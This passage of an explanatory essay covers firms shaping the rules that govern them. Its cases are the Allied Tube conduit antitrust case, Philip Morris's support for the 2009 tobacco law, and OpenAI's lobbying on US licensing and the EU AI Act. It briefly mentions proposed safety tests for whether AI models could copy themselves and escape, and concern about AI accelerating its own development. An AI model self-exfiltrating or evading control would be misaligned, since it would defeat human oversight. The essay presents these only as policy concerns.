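McDonnell & Miller needed only a few people in the right positions, but the makers of steel conduit brought in more than 200. Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, and in 1980 nearly all of it was steel. Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had begun to offer flexible plastic conduit made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC). Carlon said its product was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits.

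Carlon asked the NFPA in September 1978 to add PVC conduit to the electrical code. A specialist panel rejected the proposal at first, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. NFPA rules limited any single interest to a third of a panel's seats so that no one industry could dominate it. But the proposal also needed a simple majority at the annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

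The steel companies agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. They recruited 230 people and together paid more than $100,000 for their memberships, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of its national sales director. At the meeting in Boston in May 1980, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal.

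After an inconclusive voice vote, the members held a standing vote and sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 to 390, which kept PVC conduit out of the 1981 code. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured the proposal by 390 to 164. Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Carlon had also sought support from the plastics industry and fire marshals, but it signed up no extra members. It did not learn until around 18 April that opponents could move from the floor to send the proposal back, and by then it was too late for new members to qualify.

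Allied argued that PVC conduit might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes. The trial judge told the jury that this concern had an objective scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that the conduit was unsafe. But the danger of fumes in tall buildings did not obviously justify keeping the product out of small ones. The NFPA allowed PVC conduit in buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code, and in all buildings in its 1987 code. These decisions show that the NFPA could deal with the concern without excluding the product altogether, though they do not prove that the fumes were harmless.

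The jury found Allied liable for unreasonably restraining trade and awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which triples to $11.4 million under antitrust law. The award covered only sales that Carlon lost because the code's omission of PVC conduit stigmatised its product. Carlon sought no damages for sales it lost because governments adopted the code as law.

### Why antitrust law mostly leaves lobbying alone

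The trial judge then set the verdict aside because he thought the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected Allied. Under this doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, antitrust law does not apply to efforts to influence the government, even when their purpose is to hurt a competitor.

The first case grew out of the rivalry between railways and trucks that interested Stigler. Twenty-four eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for stricter limits on truck weights and higher taxes on heavy trucks. They argued that heavy trucks damaged roads and endangered drivers. The firm disguised much of its material as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. The truckers said the campaign had persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier loads, and they sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The trial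 court found that the railroads sought these laws solely to destroy the truckers as competitors.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that elected officials cannot represent people who are not free to say what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. He added that people who hope to profit from a law probably supply much of the information governments act on. He called the railroads' deception reprehensible, though the truckers had used the same technique, but held that it made no difference under the Sherman Act.

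In the second case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), large mine owners and a union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to raise minimum wages, allegedly to drive smaller coal producers out of business. The Court extended the protection to lobbying the executive branch.

The doctrine has an exception for shams, in which a company pretends to seek government action but is using the process itself to hurt a competitor. The Court first applied it in *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). A group of trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose virtually every licence application by their competitors, whatever its merits, to deter them from applying. The Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Justice William Douglas wrote that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not protected when an agency or court is deciding a case.

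### Why the doctrine did not protect Allied

Allied argued that influencing the electrical code was the most effective way to influence the law. Governments relied heavily on the code and lacked the expertise to second-guess it. The Supreme Court accepted that Allied had genuinely tried to influence governments, so its conduct was not a sham, but voted seven to two to deny it protection.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. No government had given the NFPA official authority, and its members included companies that had a financial interest in the outcome and did not answer to voters. Allied had also gone beyond persuasion, because its recruits cast the votes that decided the standard. Brennan added that obeying the NFPA's rules was not enough, because those rules had not kept interested companies from controlling the vote. An agreement on a product standard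 is in part an agreement not to trade in products that fail it, and antitrust law has long applied to agreements among competitors. The same concern arises when AI companies seek antitrust exemptions to cooperate on safety.

Allied could still lobby state and local governments, run publicity campaigns, and present accurate scientific evidence to the NFPA. Brennan conceded that the case was "close to the line". The Court decided only whether Allied was immune and left the appeals court's ruling on liability in place. The appeals court had held that evidence of a real hazard did not excuse packing the meeting. But in Hydrolevel, the Supreme Court had noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation of a code reasonably supported by safety concerns, so neither decision makes every honest safety objection risky.

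Justice Byron White, dissenting, feared that companies would nonetheless hesitate to raise such objections. Someone who sincerely argued that a competitor's product was dangerous might have to defend that view before a jury and face triple damages. He also doubted that codes would be any good without the people who design and make the products. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, considers their participation ethical when committees balance the competing interests and members disclose their own and act in good faith. The NFPA already limited each interest's share of seats on its specialist panel, but the annual meeting that overruled the panel had no such limit. The association later changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

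### Misleading a committee and misleading a legislature

A company that corrupts a private standards body to hurt a competitor can therefore owe triple damages, while one that misleads a legislature for the same purpose usually owes nothing under antitrust law. The Noerr ruling would probably have protected Allied if it had secretly paid for a citizens' campaign urging states to ban plastic conduit, and would probably have protected the Edison company's quiet support of Harold Brown. Laws against fraud and bribery still apply, and the Court suggested in the Allied case that lies told under oath to a legislative committee might not be immune from antitrust liability.

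The justification is that voters can remove legislators who serve a private interest but can't remove members of an engineering committee. This is less convincing when legislators adopt a committee's work almost unread. The appeals court answered that more than half of the states and cities in the 1982 survey had either amended the electrical code or declined to adopt it, so Allied could have lobbied them directly. But those that amended it left about nine-tenths of its articles unchanged.

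The distinction also limits what a victim can recover. Allied told the Supreme Court that most of the harm to competition came from governments adopting the code, and Brennan did not dispute this. But the damages covered only the harm the code caused on its own in the market.

The Court later made the sham exception harder to use. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), Columbia had brought a copyright claim against the owners of a Palm Springs hotel who rented videodiscs to guests, and the owners called the claim a sham. The Court held that a lawsuit keeps its protection from antitrust liability unless it is "objectively baseless", and that a court examines the motive only if the suit is baseless. A company with a plausible legal claim can therefore sue a competitor mainly to hurt it without losing that protection. *Noerr-Pennington* (2014),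 a law journal article, describes the resulting exception as narrow.

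## Philip Morris and the 2009 American tobacco law

Antitrust law seldom applies to lobbying, so Philip Morris was free to spend most of a decade pressing Congress to regulate cigarettes while its main competitors fought the idea. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) reports that tobacco killed an estimated 440,000 Americans a year. The hazard was beyond doubt, but people argued about why Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold half the country's cigarettes, wanted the law.

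Philip Morris had earlier opposed regulation. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the company and four other manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in March 2000, finding that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began to say it favoured regulation. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard remained opposed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate bill gives FDA power over tobacco* (2009).

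### Public and private reasons

A 1998 settlement with 46 states required the tobacco companies to make internal documents public. In the summer of 2004, McDaniel and Malone searched an online library of Philip Morris's papers dated from October 1998 onwards. They began with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy" and added names and phrases as they came across them. They found more than 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant.

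In June 2000, Philip Morris said publicly that the industry would benefit from knowing what the rules were. It then paid for 12 focus groups to learn which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with the claim that regulation would help ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke.

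Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president, gave the board of directors a different emphasis in March 2001. He presented regulation as part of a plan to end the company's isolation and make people see it as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's polling that month suggested that this could work. Half of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but the share fell to 35% once they knew that it supported FDA regulation.

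In both public and private, the company said that some regulation was inevitable and that waiting risked a harsher law, so predictability was probably a genuine reason for its support. But its early public statements left out the reason McDaniel and Malone consider the main one, the company's image. Mark Berlind, a lawyer for its parent company, Altria, later said in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* that supporting the legislation would "solidify" Philip Morris's reputation as the most responsible manufacturer.

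Philip Morris probably also saw regulation as protection from lawsuits. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, quote a 1998 company paper in which adults would continue to assume the "inherent" risks of smoking while the government kept them informed about those risks. They read it as a plan to shift responsibility away from the manufacturer. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who studied the industry's efforts to influence an expert report commissioned by the FDA, found a 1999 Philip Morris presentation that called it desirable to "work with regulators" on measuring harm reduction. The company was still fighting the FDA in court at the time.

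McDaniel and Malone report no document in which Philip Morris planned to freeze its rivals' market shares. They found, however, that the company valued its rivals' opposition. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that their opposition was "actually a good thing" because it would stop people from seeing the effort as pro-tobacco. McDaniel and Malone's search could easily have missed a commercial plan, since most of the relevant documents date from 2000 and 2001 and the library then held none from 2004.

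### From the 2001 bills to the 2009 law

The company was specific about the regulation it wanted. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a draft Senate bill would repeal limits on state law, he told the senator's staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill. In 2001 the company favoured two milder bills but tried to hide its support. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back the House bill, but its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points for the bill's sponsor and a letter he could use to recruit co-sponsors.

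Both 2001 bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stricter bill, which several large health organisations also supported and which became the basis of the 2009 law. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, insisted that the company had changed its position and the health groups had not. According to Myers in the 2007 article *FDA legislation*, the new bill had none of the loopholes of the 2001 bills. McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris had endorsed the 2004 version knowing that it would fail in negotiations between the House and Senate, as it did. But the company kept supporting the legislation until it passed in 2009, so a bluff cannot fully explain the endorsement.

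Compared with the company's demands in 2001, the final law was a mixed result:

| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|
| No power for the FDA to eliminate nicotine | The FDA may reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit, but the FDA must consider technical feasibility and the risk of a black market |
| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack | Picture warnings on half of the front and back |
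| Continued use of "light" and "ultra light" | Banned these terms |
| Continued federal limits on state law | Let states regulate advertising, but not the product itself, except for fire safety |

### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", mainly because it limited advertising and new products. NBC News reported the nickname as early as 2007, in *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume*. Higgins (2009), in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*, put Philip Morris's market share at about 51% and that of Reynolds, its nearest competitor, at about 28%.

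The law put into force the advertising rules that the FDA had tried to impose in 1996. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* lists bans on sponsoring sports and entertainment events, on outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, and on colour or pictures in most advertising that children might see. These rules applied to Marlboro too, but a well-known brand needs advertising less than one trying to win smokers over. Maura Payne, a Reynolds spokeswoman, told Higgins that if companies can say less to customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place".

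The law also contained a grandfather clause that let products on sale by 15 February 2007 stay on the market without FDA review, while later ones generally needed the agency's clearance. The clause protected Camel as well as Marlboro, but it made it harder for Reynolds or any other company to overtake Philip Morris, the market leader, with new products. A stock analyst quoted by NBC News believed that Philip Morris was also well ahead in developing a less harmful product, which would have given it a better chance of passing the review.

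A third provision banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but exempted menthol, the only one with a large market. Philip Morris sold menthol Marlboros, but the leading menthol brand was Newport, made by Lorillard, one of the law's main opponents. The exemption therefore protected the established companies in general.

Altria denied that the law would favour it. Its spokesman Bill Phelps told Higgins that all manufacturers would have to "operate at the same high standards". The Congressional Record (2009) describes a special category of small manufacturers that the FDA would help to comply. The law also carried a serious risk for the market leader, because it allowed the FDA to order companies to cut nicotine to non-addictive levels.

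In August 2009 Reynolds, Lorillard and several other companies challenged the advertising rules in court as a violation of free speech. Philip Morris did not join them, although its parent company's chief executive had raised free-speech objections in his letter endorsing the law. The rules may have hurt Philip Morris less than its rivals, or the company may not have wanted to damage the reputation it was trying to build.

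### Why health groups split

By 2009 more than 1,000 health and faith groups supported the bill, including the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. They were the Baptists in Yandle's theory, but they knew that Philip Morris was their ally. Myers wrote that the company's endorsement had led supporters to review the bill again, and they had decided to judge it by whether it would save lives. Vince Willmore, a spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, conceded to Higgins that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris's position. He thought that shrinking the whole market mattered more than any one company's share.

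Myers also argued that opposition from every other tobacco company showed that most of the industry thought the bill would hurt it. Their opposition is weak evidence that the bill was good for health, since they would also have opposed a law that merely helped Philip Morris at their expense.

Joel Nitzkin, who chaired the tobacco control task force of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris", Anne Landman reported for the website PR Watch. He objected that it protected cigarettes already on sale and made it harder to introduce products that might be less harmful. According to Landman's *Public Health Physicians*, he said after the law passed that the company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had negotiated it between them. Myers had credited the drafting to Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman. The company's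 papers show that its law firm had drafted model legislation by March 2001, but they are not enough to establish who shaped the later bill.

Glantz and colleagues based their criticism on earlier compromises. The 1965 law that put health warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising, and companies later cited the warnings as a defence in court. In 1970 health advocates worked with the industry to ban cigarette advertisements from television and radio. The ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry, which were affecting smokers more than the advertisements. By contrast, campaigners won smoke-free flights without the industry's consent.

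Some critics objected most to the law's scientific advisory committee, which reserved three non-voting seats for tobacco manufacturers and growers. In 2006, a federal judge had found that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law and had used seats on an earlier government working group to obstruct research into the health effects of cigarettes.

The split suited Philip Morris. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports Malone's conclusion that the company had planned to divide public health groups. After one of its executives boasted of having "partnered" with the leading health organisations, those organisations wrote to the company demanding that it stop using the word.

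### What happened to the market

If the law had locked in market shares, Marlboro should have kept its lead and its challengers should have stalled. Marlboro did keep its lead, with the brand's retail share at 41.8% in 2009, according to Altria, and 39.5% by October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). Philip Morris as a whole still had about half the market in Altria's *2014 Annual Report*, but it had already held more than half by 2004, so the law did not create its dominance.

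Some rival brands gained market share after the law passed. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* (Miller Lo, Young and colleagues, 2022) estimated shares from a national survey that asked smokers their usual brand, weighting each answer by how much the person smoked. Between 2014 and 2019, Natural American Spirit nearly doubled its share and Newport's grew by 17.6%, while Camel's fell by 13%. Pall Mall, a Reynolds brand, had grown strongly from 2002 to 2013, which includes the law's first four years. Much of the change came from Reynolds's merger with Lorillard, which the tobacco law did not cause.

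International evidence also suggests that the advertising limits had little effect on competition. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) compared market concentration in 64 countries from 2001 to 2017, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of every company's market share, and equals 1 for a monopoly. Philip Morris's 51% and Reynolds's 28% contribute 0.34. A country's first complete ban on advertising in at least one medium raised the index by 0.06 on average, from a typical level of 0.44. Mirza gives the same explanation as Payne, that companies have to rely on the goodwill they have already built up, and big companies have more of it.

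But Mirza found no effect in developed countries, and little or no effect from limited bans in developing ones. The United States had banned broadcast advertising decades earlier, and the 1998 settlement had closed most other traditional channels. Miller Lo and colleagues report that by 2019 cigarette companies were spending 93.4% of their promotional budgets on price discounts. There was less advertising left for the 2009 rules to restrict than the monopoly argument assumed.

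The FDA's review of new products, which now covers e-cigarettes, may have mattered more, but it did not give Altria control of the e-cigarette market. Altria sold its stake in the vaping company Juul and bought a competitor, NJOY, for $2.75 billion in 2023. A ruling in a patent dispute, not the FDA's review, then blocked imports and sales of NJOY's Ace products. Altria wrote down its vaping business by $1.3 billion in one quarter, according to Click2Houston's *Altria earnings fall short amid lower cigarette sales* (2026).

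Altria's chief executive named the pace of FDA authorisations as one of the company's obstacles and said that illegal products made up more than 70% of the e-cigarette market, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's fourth quarter revenues dip*. Altria has an interest in that claim because it wants the government to act against the sellers of illegal products. If the figure is even roughly right, FDA review has mostly held back the companies that comply with it.

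### What happened to smoking

Americans have continued to smoke less, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Smoking was already falling before 2009, and a federal tax increase of 61.6 cents a pack took effect that year. Many smokers also later moved to other nicotine products. Altria says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that more than half of American nicotine users now choose smoke-free products.

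The picture warnings were not on packs during the early decline, so they cannot explain it. An appeals court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012. The agency issued new ones in 2020, and manufacturers were still winning delays in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

Consumption of menthol cigarettes has declined much less than that of others. Miller Lo and colleagues cite a finding that non-menthol cigarettes accounted for 91% of the fall in consumption between 2009 and 2018. The finding shows how large a market the flavour ban exempted, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the exemption, because the law also left ordinary tobacco-flavoured cigarettes on sale and menthol had been declining less since 2000. In April 2021, almost twelve years after Congress exempted menthol, the FDA announced that it intended to ban it.

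The law removed fruit- and sweet-flavoured cigarettes from the market and the word "light" from packaging, and it gave the FDA powers that no federal agency had held. None of these studies isolates the law's effect on deaths or the number of smokers.

### The price of the company's support

The 2009 law could serve both the public and Philip Morris. It gave the FDA real authority over tobacco, and it let Philip Morris present itself as a responsible company under government supervision. Glantz and colleagues thought even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris was the market leader.

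The company's support still required concessions, though smaller ones than the nickname implied. The ban on eliminating nicotine can be traced to the company's recorded demands, but even Glantz and colleagues did not consider it a serious obstacle, because the FDA could still cut nicotine drastically. They were more worried about the industry's committee seats, the tests that gave companies grounds to sue over new rules, and the loss of states' power to regulate the product. States had used that power to require cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry was blocking federal action.

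By 2009, the bill's supporters may no longer have needed to make these concessions. Glantz and colleagues point out that the supporters had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and did not reopen them after the Democrats won in 2008. The Senate voted 84 to 11 to begin debate, according to KFF Health News' *Senate Begins Debate On FDA Regulation Of Tobacco*. That margin suggests that a stricter bill could have lost some votes and still passed, but some of the 84 senators may have voted yes because the largest cigarette maker had endorsed the bill.

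## OpenAI's call for licensing and the lobbying over Europe's AI Act

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier, whereas Philip Morris had sold cigarettes for generations before it asked Congress to regulate them. In 2022, OpenAI had asked European officials to keep its models out of the strictest category of the AI Act, then a planned European Union law on artificial intelligence.

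### What Altman proposed to license

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts to audit compliance. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes a looser version of the proposal, "licensing or registration requirements". Registration would normally be a much lighter burden, because a company would only have to notify the government, not wait for permission.

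Altman gave no figure for the licensing threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest method would be to measure the computing power used to make a model, with a cut-off that could change as algorithms improved. He preferred to test what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency. He wanted one for when models approached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

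These answers are hard to reconcile. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, so a threshold based on manipulation might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If licences applied only to much later systems, the proposal would have placed little burden on the company for years.

Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, researchers and open-source projects worked under lighter rules. He said one danger of regulation was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

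### The charge that licences would shut out rivals

Some of the first warnings came at the hearing itself, where Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who also wanted a new agency, said that regulatory capture could produce rules that looked like action but mainly kept out small companies. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman said he expected only a few companies to build the most advanced models and saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit, he said, was that there would be fewer companies to watch, though he added there should be enough to give consumers a choice.

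The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI regulation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He identified the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

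All three critics had interests of their own. Meta gave away the trained parameters of its Llama models, and Andreessen and Ng invested in AI start-ups. But they identified a real problem with licensing. A threshold exempts a small company only until it trains a model good enough to compete with the leaders, and then it needs the agency's permission. An agency might also refuse to license any open-weight model if it insisted on being able to stop dangerous ones. OpenAI could switch off a model that ran on its own servers, but Meta could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

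Altman replied days after the hearing that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should apply only to models above a capability threshold. An OpenAI blog post that month also said that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and wanted to address the dangers well before disaster was imminent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Hinton's departure is good evidence that some of the fear was sincere, though it does not show that licences were the right remedy.

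IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress created no licensing system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but not to get approval before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is therefore unknown how much a licence would have hurt OpenAI's competitors.

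### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, based duties mainly on how people would use a system. A system for a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applicants, had to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. This suited programs built for one purpose, but GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had many uses, from screening applicants to writing poetry. In 2022 EU governments and members of the European Parliament proposed amendments to cover such general-purpose models.

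Perrigo's *TIME* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) drew on European Commission documents that the magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source said the employees "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with detailed suggestions.

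One of OpenAI's suggestions was to change a draft exemption for developers that forbade high-risk uses of their models. Under the draft, a developer would lose the exemption if it had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any developer that forbade high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

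The objection was sound, because a safety law should not penalise a company for investigating its own product. But the replacement would have let a developer escape the high-risk requirements by doing roughly what OpenAI said it already did. It would also have suited closed models better than open ones. OpenAI explained in the white paper that it could review customers and stop repeated abuse because they used GPT-3 through OpenAI's own service. A developer that published its model's parameters would have had fewer ways to show that it was preventing misuse. The paper does not mention this advantage or show that OpenAI was seeking it.

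The company made three other requests:

- It wanted to delete an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text could pass for a human's. Another part of the Act already required developers to disclose AI-generated content, and OpenAI thought that was enough.
- It wanted to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time. If an update turned out to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer would have to withdraw it and have it assessed.
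- It wanted narrower high-risk categories in education and employment, so that a model could suggest the text of a job advertisement without counting as high-risk.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the version of the act that Parliament approved in June 2023. Parliament left out the amendment on human-like text and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He said that in the white paper, OpenAI was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself.

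The papers do not prove that OpenAI caused these changes. Microsoft, Google and the U.S. government had also lobbied for similar ones. The government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) praised the Act's design but raised concerns about the latest draft. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the non-paper's warning that complying with the risk-management duties would be "in some cases impossible" for some developers of general-purpose AI, who may not know how customers use their systems.

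OpenAI told *TIME* that European policymakers had asked for its overview, that the draft and the technology had since changed, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the late addition of a separate category for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Parliament gave developers of these models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material.

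Altman told senators that licences were for future systems, and OpenAI wrote in its white paper that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. These positions do not directly contradict each other, but both would have exempted the products OpenAI was then selling. In May 2023, the month he testified, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

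### From licences to tests without a veto

Two years later, Altman opposed the kind of requirement he had once proposed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Microsoft's president, said yes. Altman still accepted that AI needed some guardrails and supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

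Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from Altman's 2023 appearance. The political setting had changed too. The 2025 hearing was about competition with China, and Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, opened it by attacking European-style regulation. Altman had said in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead, but he had still asked for licences. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had more to lose from a delayed release.

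OpenAI took a middle position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June that listed cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development among its concerns. According to CSO Online (2026), the company wanted mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a developer could release them. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman would ask Congress for more money for government testing. In 2023 he had wanted an agency that could refuse or revoke a licence, but under the new plan a developer could release a model that had failed the tests.

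The government soon exercised more control than the blueprint proposed. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted customers' names for government feedback, and that at first only customers the government had approved could use the model. The magazine described recent events as "an improvised licensing regime". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

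A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and cited an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process". OpenAI was therefore cooperating with a voluntary review while opposing a legal requirement for approval.

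### Developers or the companies that adapt their models

Between Altman's two Senate appearances, the EU had to decide which companies would have to meet the AI Act's requirements. For example, a hospital supplier might take a general-purpose model, train it further on medical records and sell the result as a diagnostic tool. The supplier knows how doctors will use the tool, but only the original developer knows how the general-purpose model was trained, and the developer can fix a defect once for every customer. Regulating uses, as IBM proposed, would put most of the burden on the supplier.

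Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) say in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the success of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. That success strengthened the case for placing duties on developers, and Parliament's version of the Act included them. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, during the final negotiations. They wanted binding rules for applications of AI, but codes of conduct, at first without penalties, for developers of foundation models.

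France and Germany each had a young developer to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, published the parameters of its first models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, raised a large investment in November 2023 from investors including Bosch and SAP. Both companies argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the Act was meant as a product-safety law and compared foundation models to programming languages, which nobody regulates for safety. He denied that Mistral wanted to block the Act.

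The small companies' position also suited the large ones. Binding rules for only the biggest models would have burdened OpenAI and Google first and spared Mistral for a time, but Mistral hoped to build models of that size itself. In February 2024, after negotiators had reached a deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the industry had manipulated European regulators by appealing to them to protect European champions. The partnership shows that Mistral's interests had moved closer to Microsoft's, but it doesn't prove that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

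The December 2023 deal put duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build products with them. Every developer must give technical information to those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to carry "systemic risk". Probably only the largest American models had exceeded that threshold at the time. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that turn a model into a high-risk product must meet the Act's separate requirements for such products.

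### How a weak duty on adapters can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, offer a reason to put duties on developers as well as adapters. In their simplest model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety, and an adapter then raises it. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

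Let *b* be the safety that the developer provides and *s* the final safety. If the product earns revenue equal to *s* and the companies split it equally, their profits are:

developer: *s*/2 − *b*²

adapter: *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next small improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

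Now suppose that the law requires adapters to deliver a final safety of at least 0.40 and requires nothing of developers. The product was already safer than that, so the rule may seem harmless. But the developer can now stop investing in safety, because the adapter must make up the difference:

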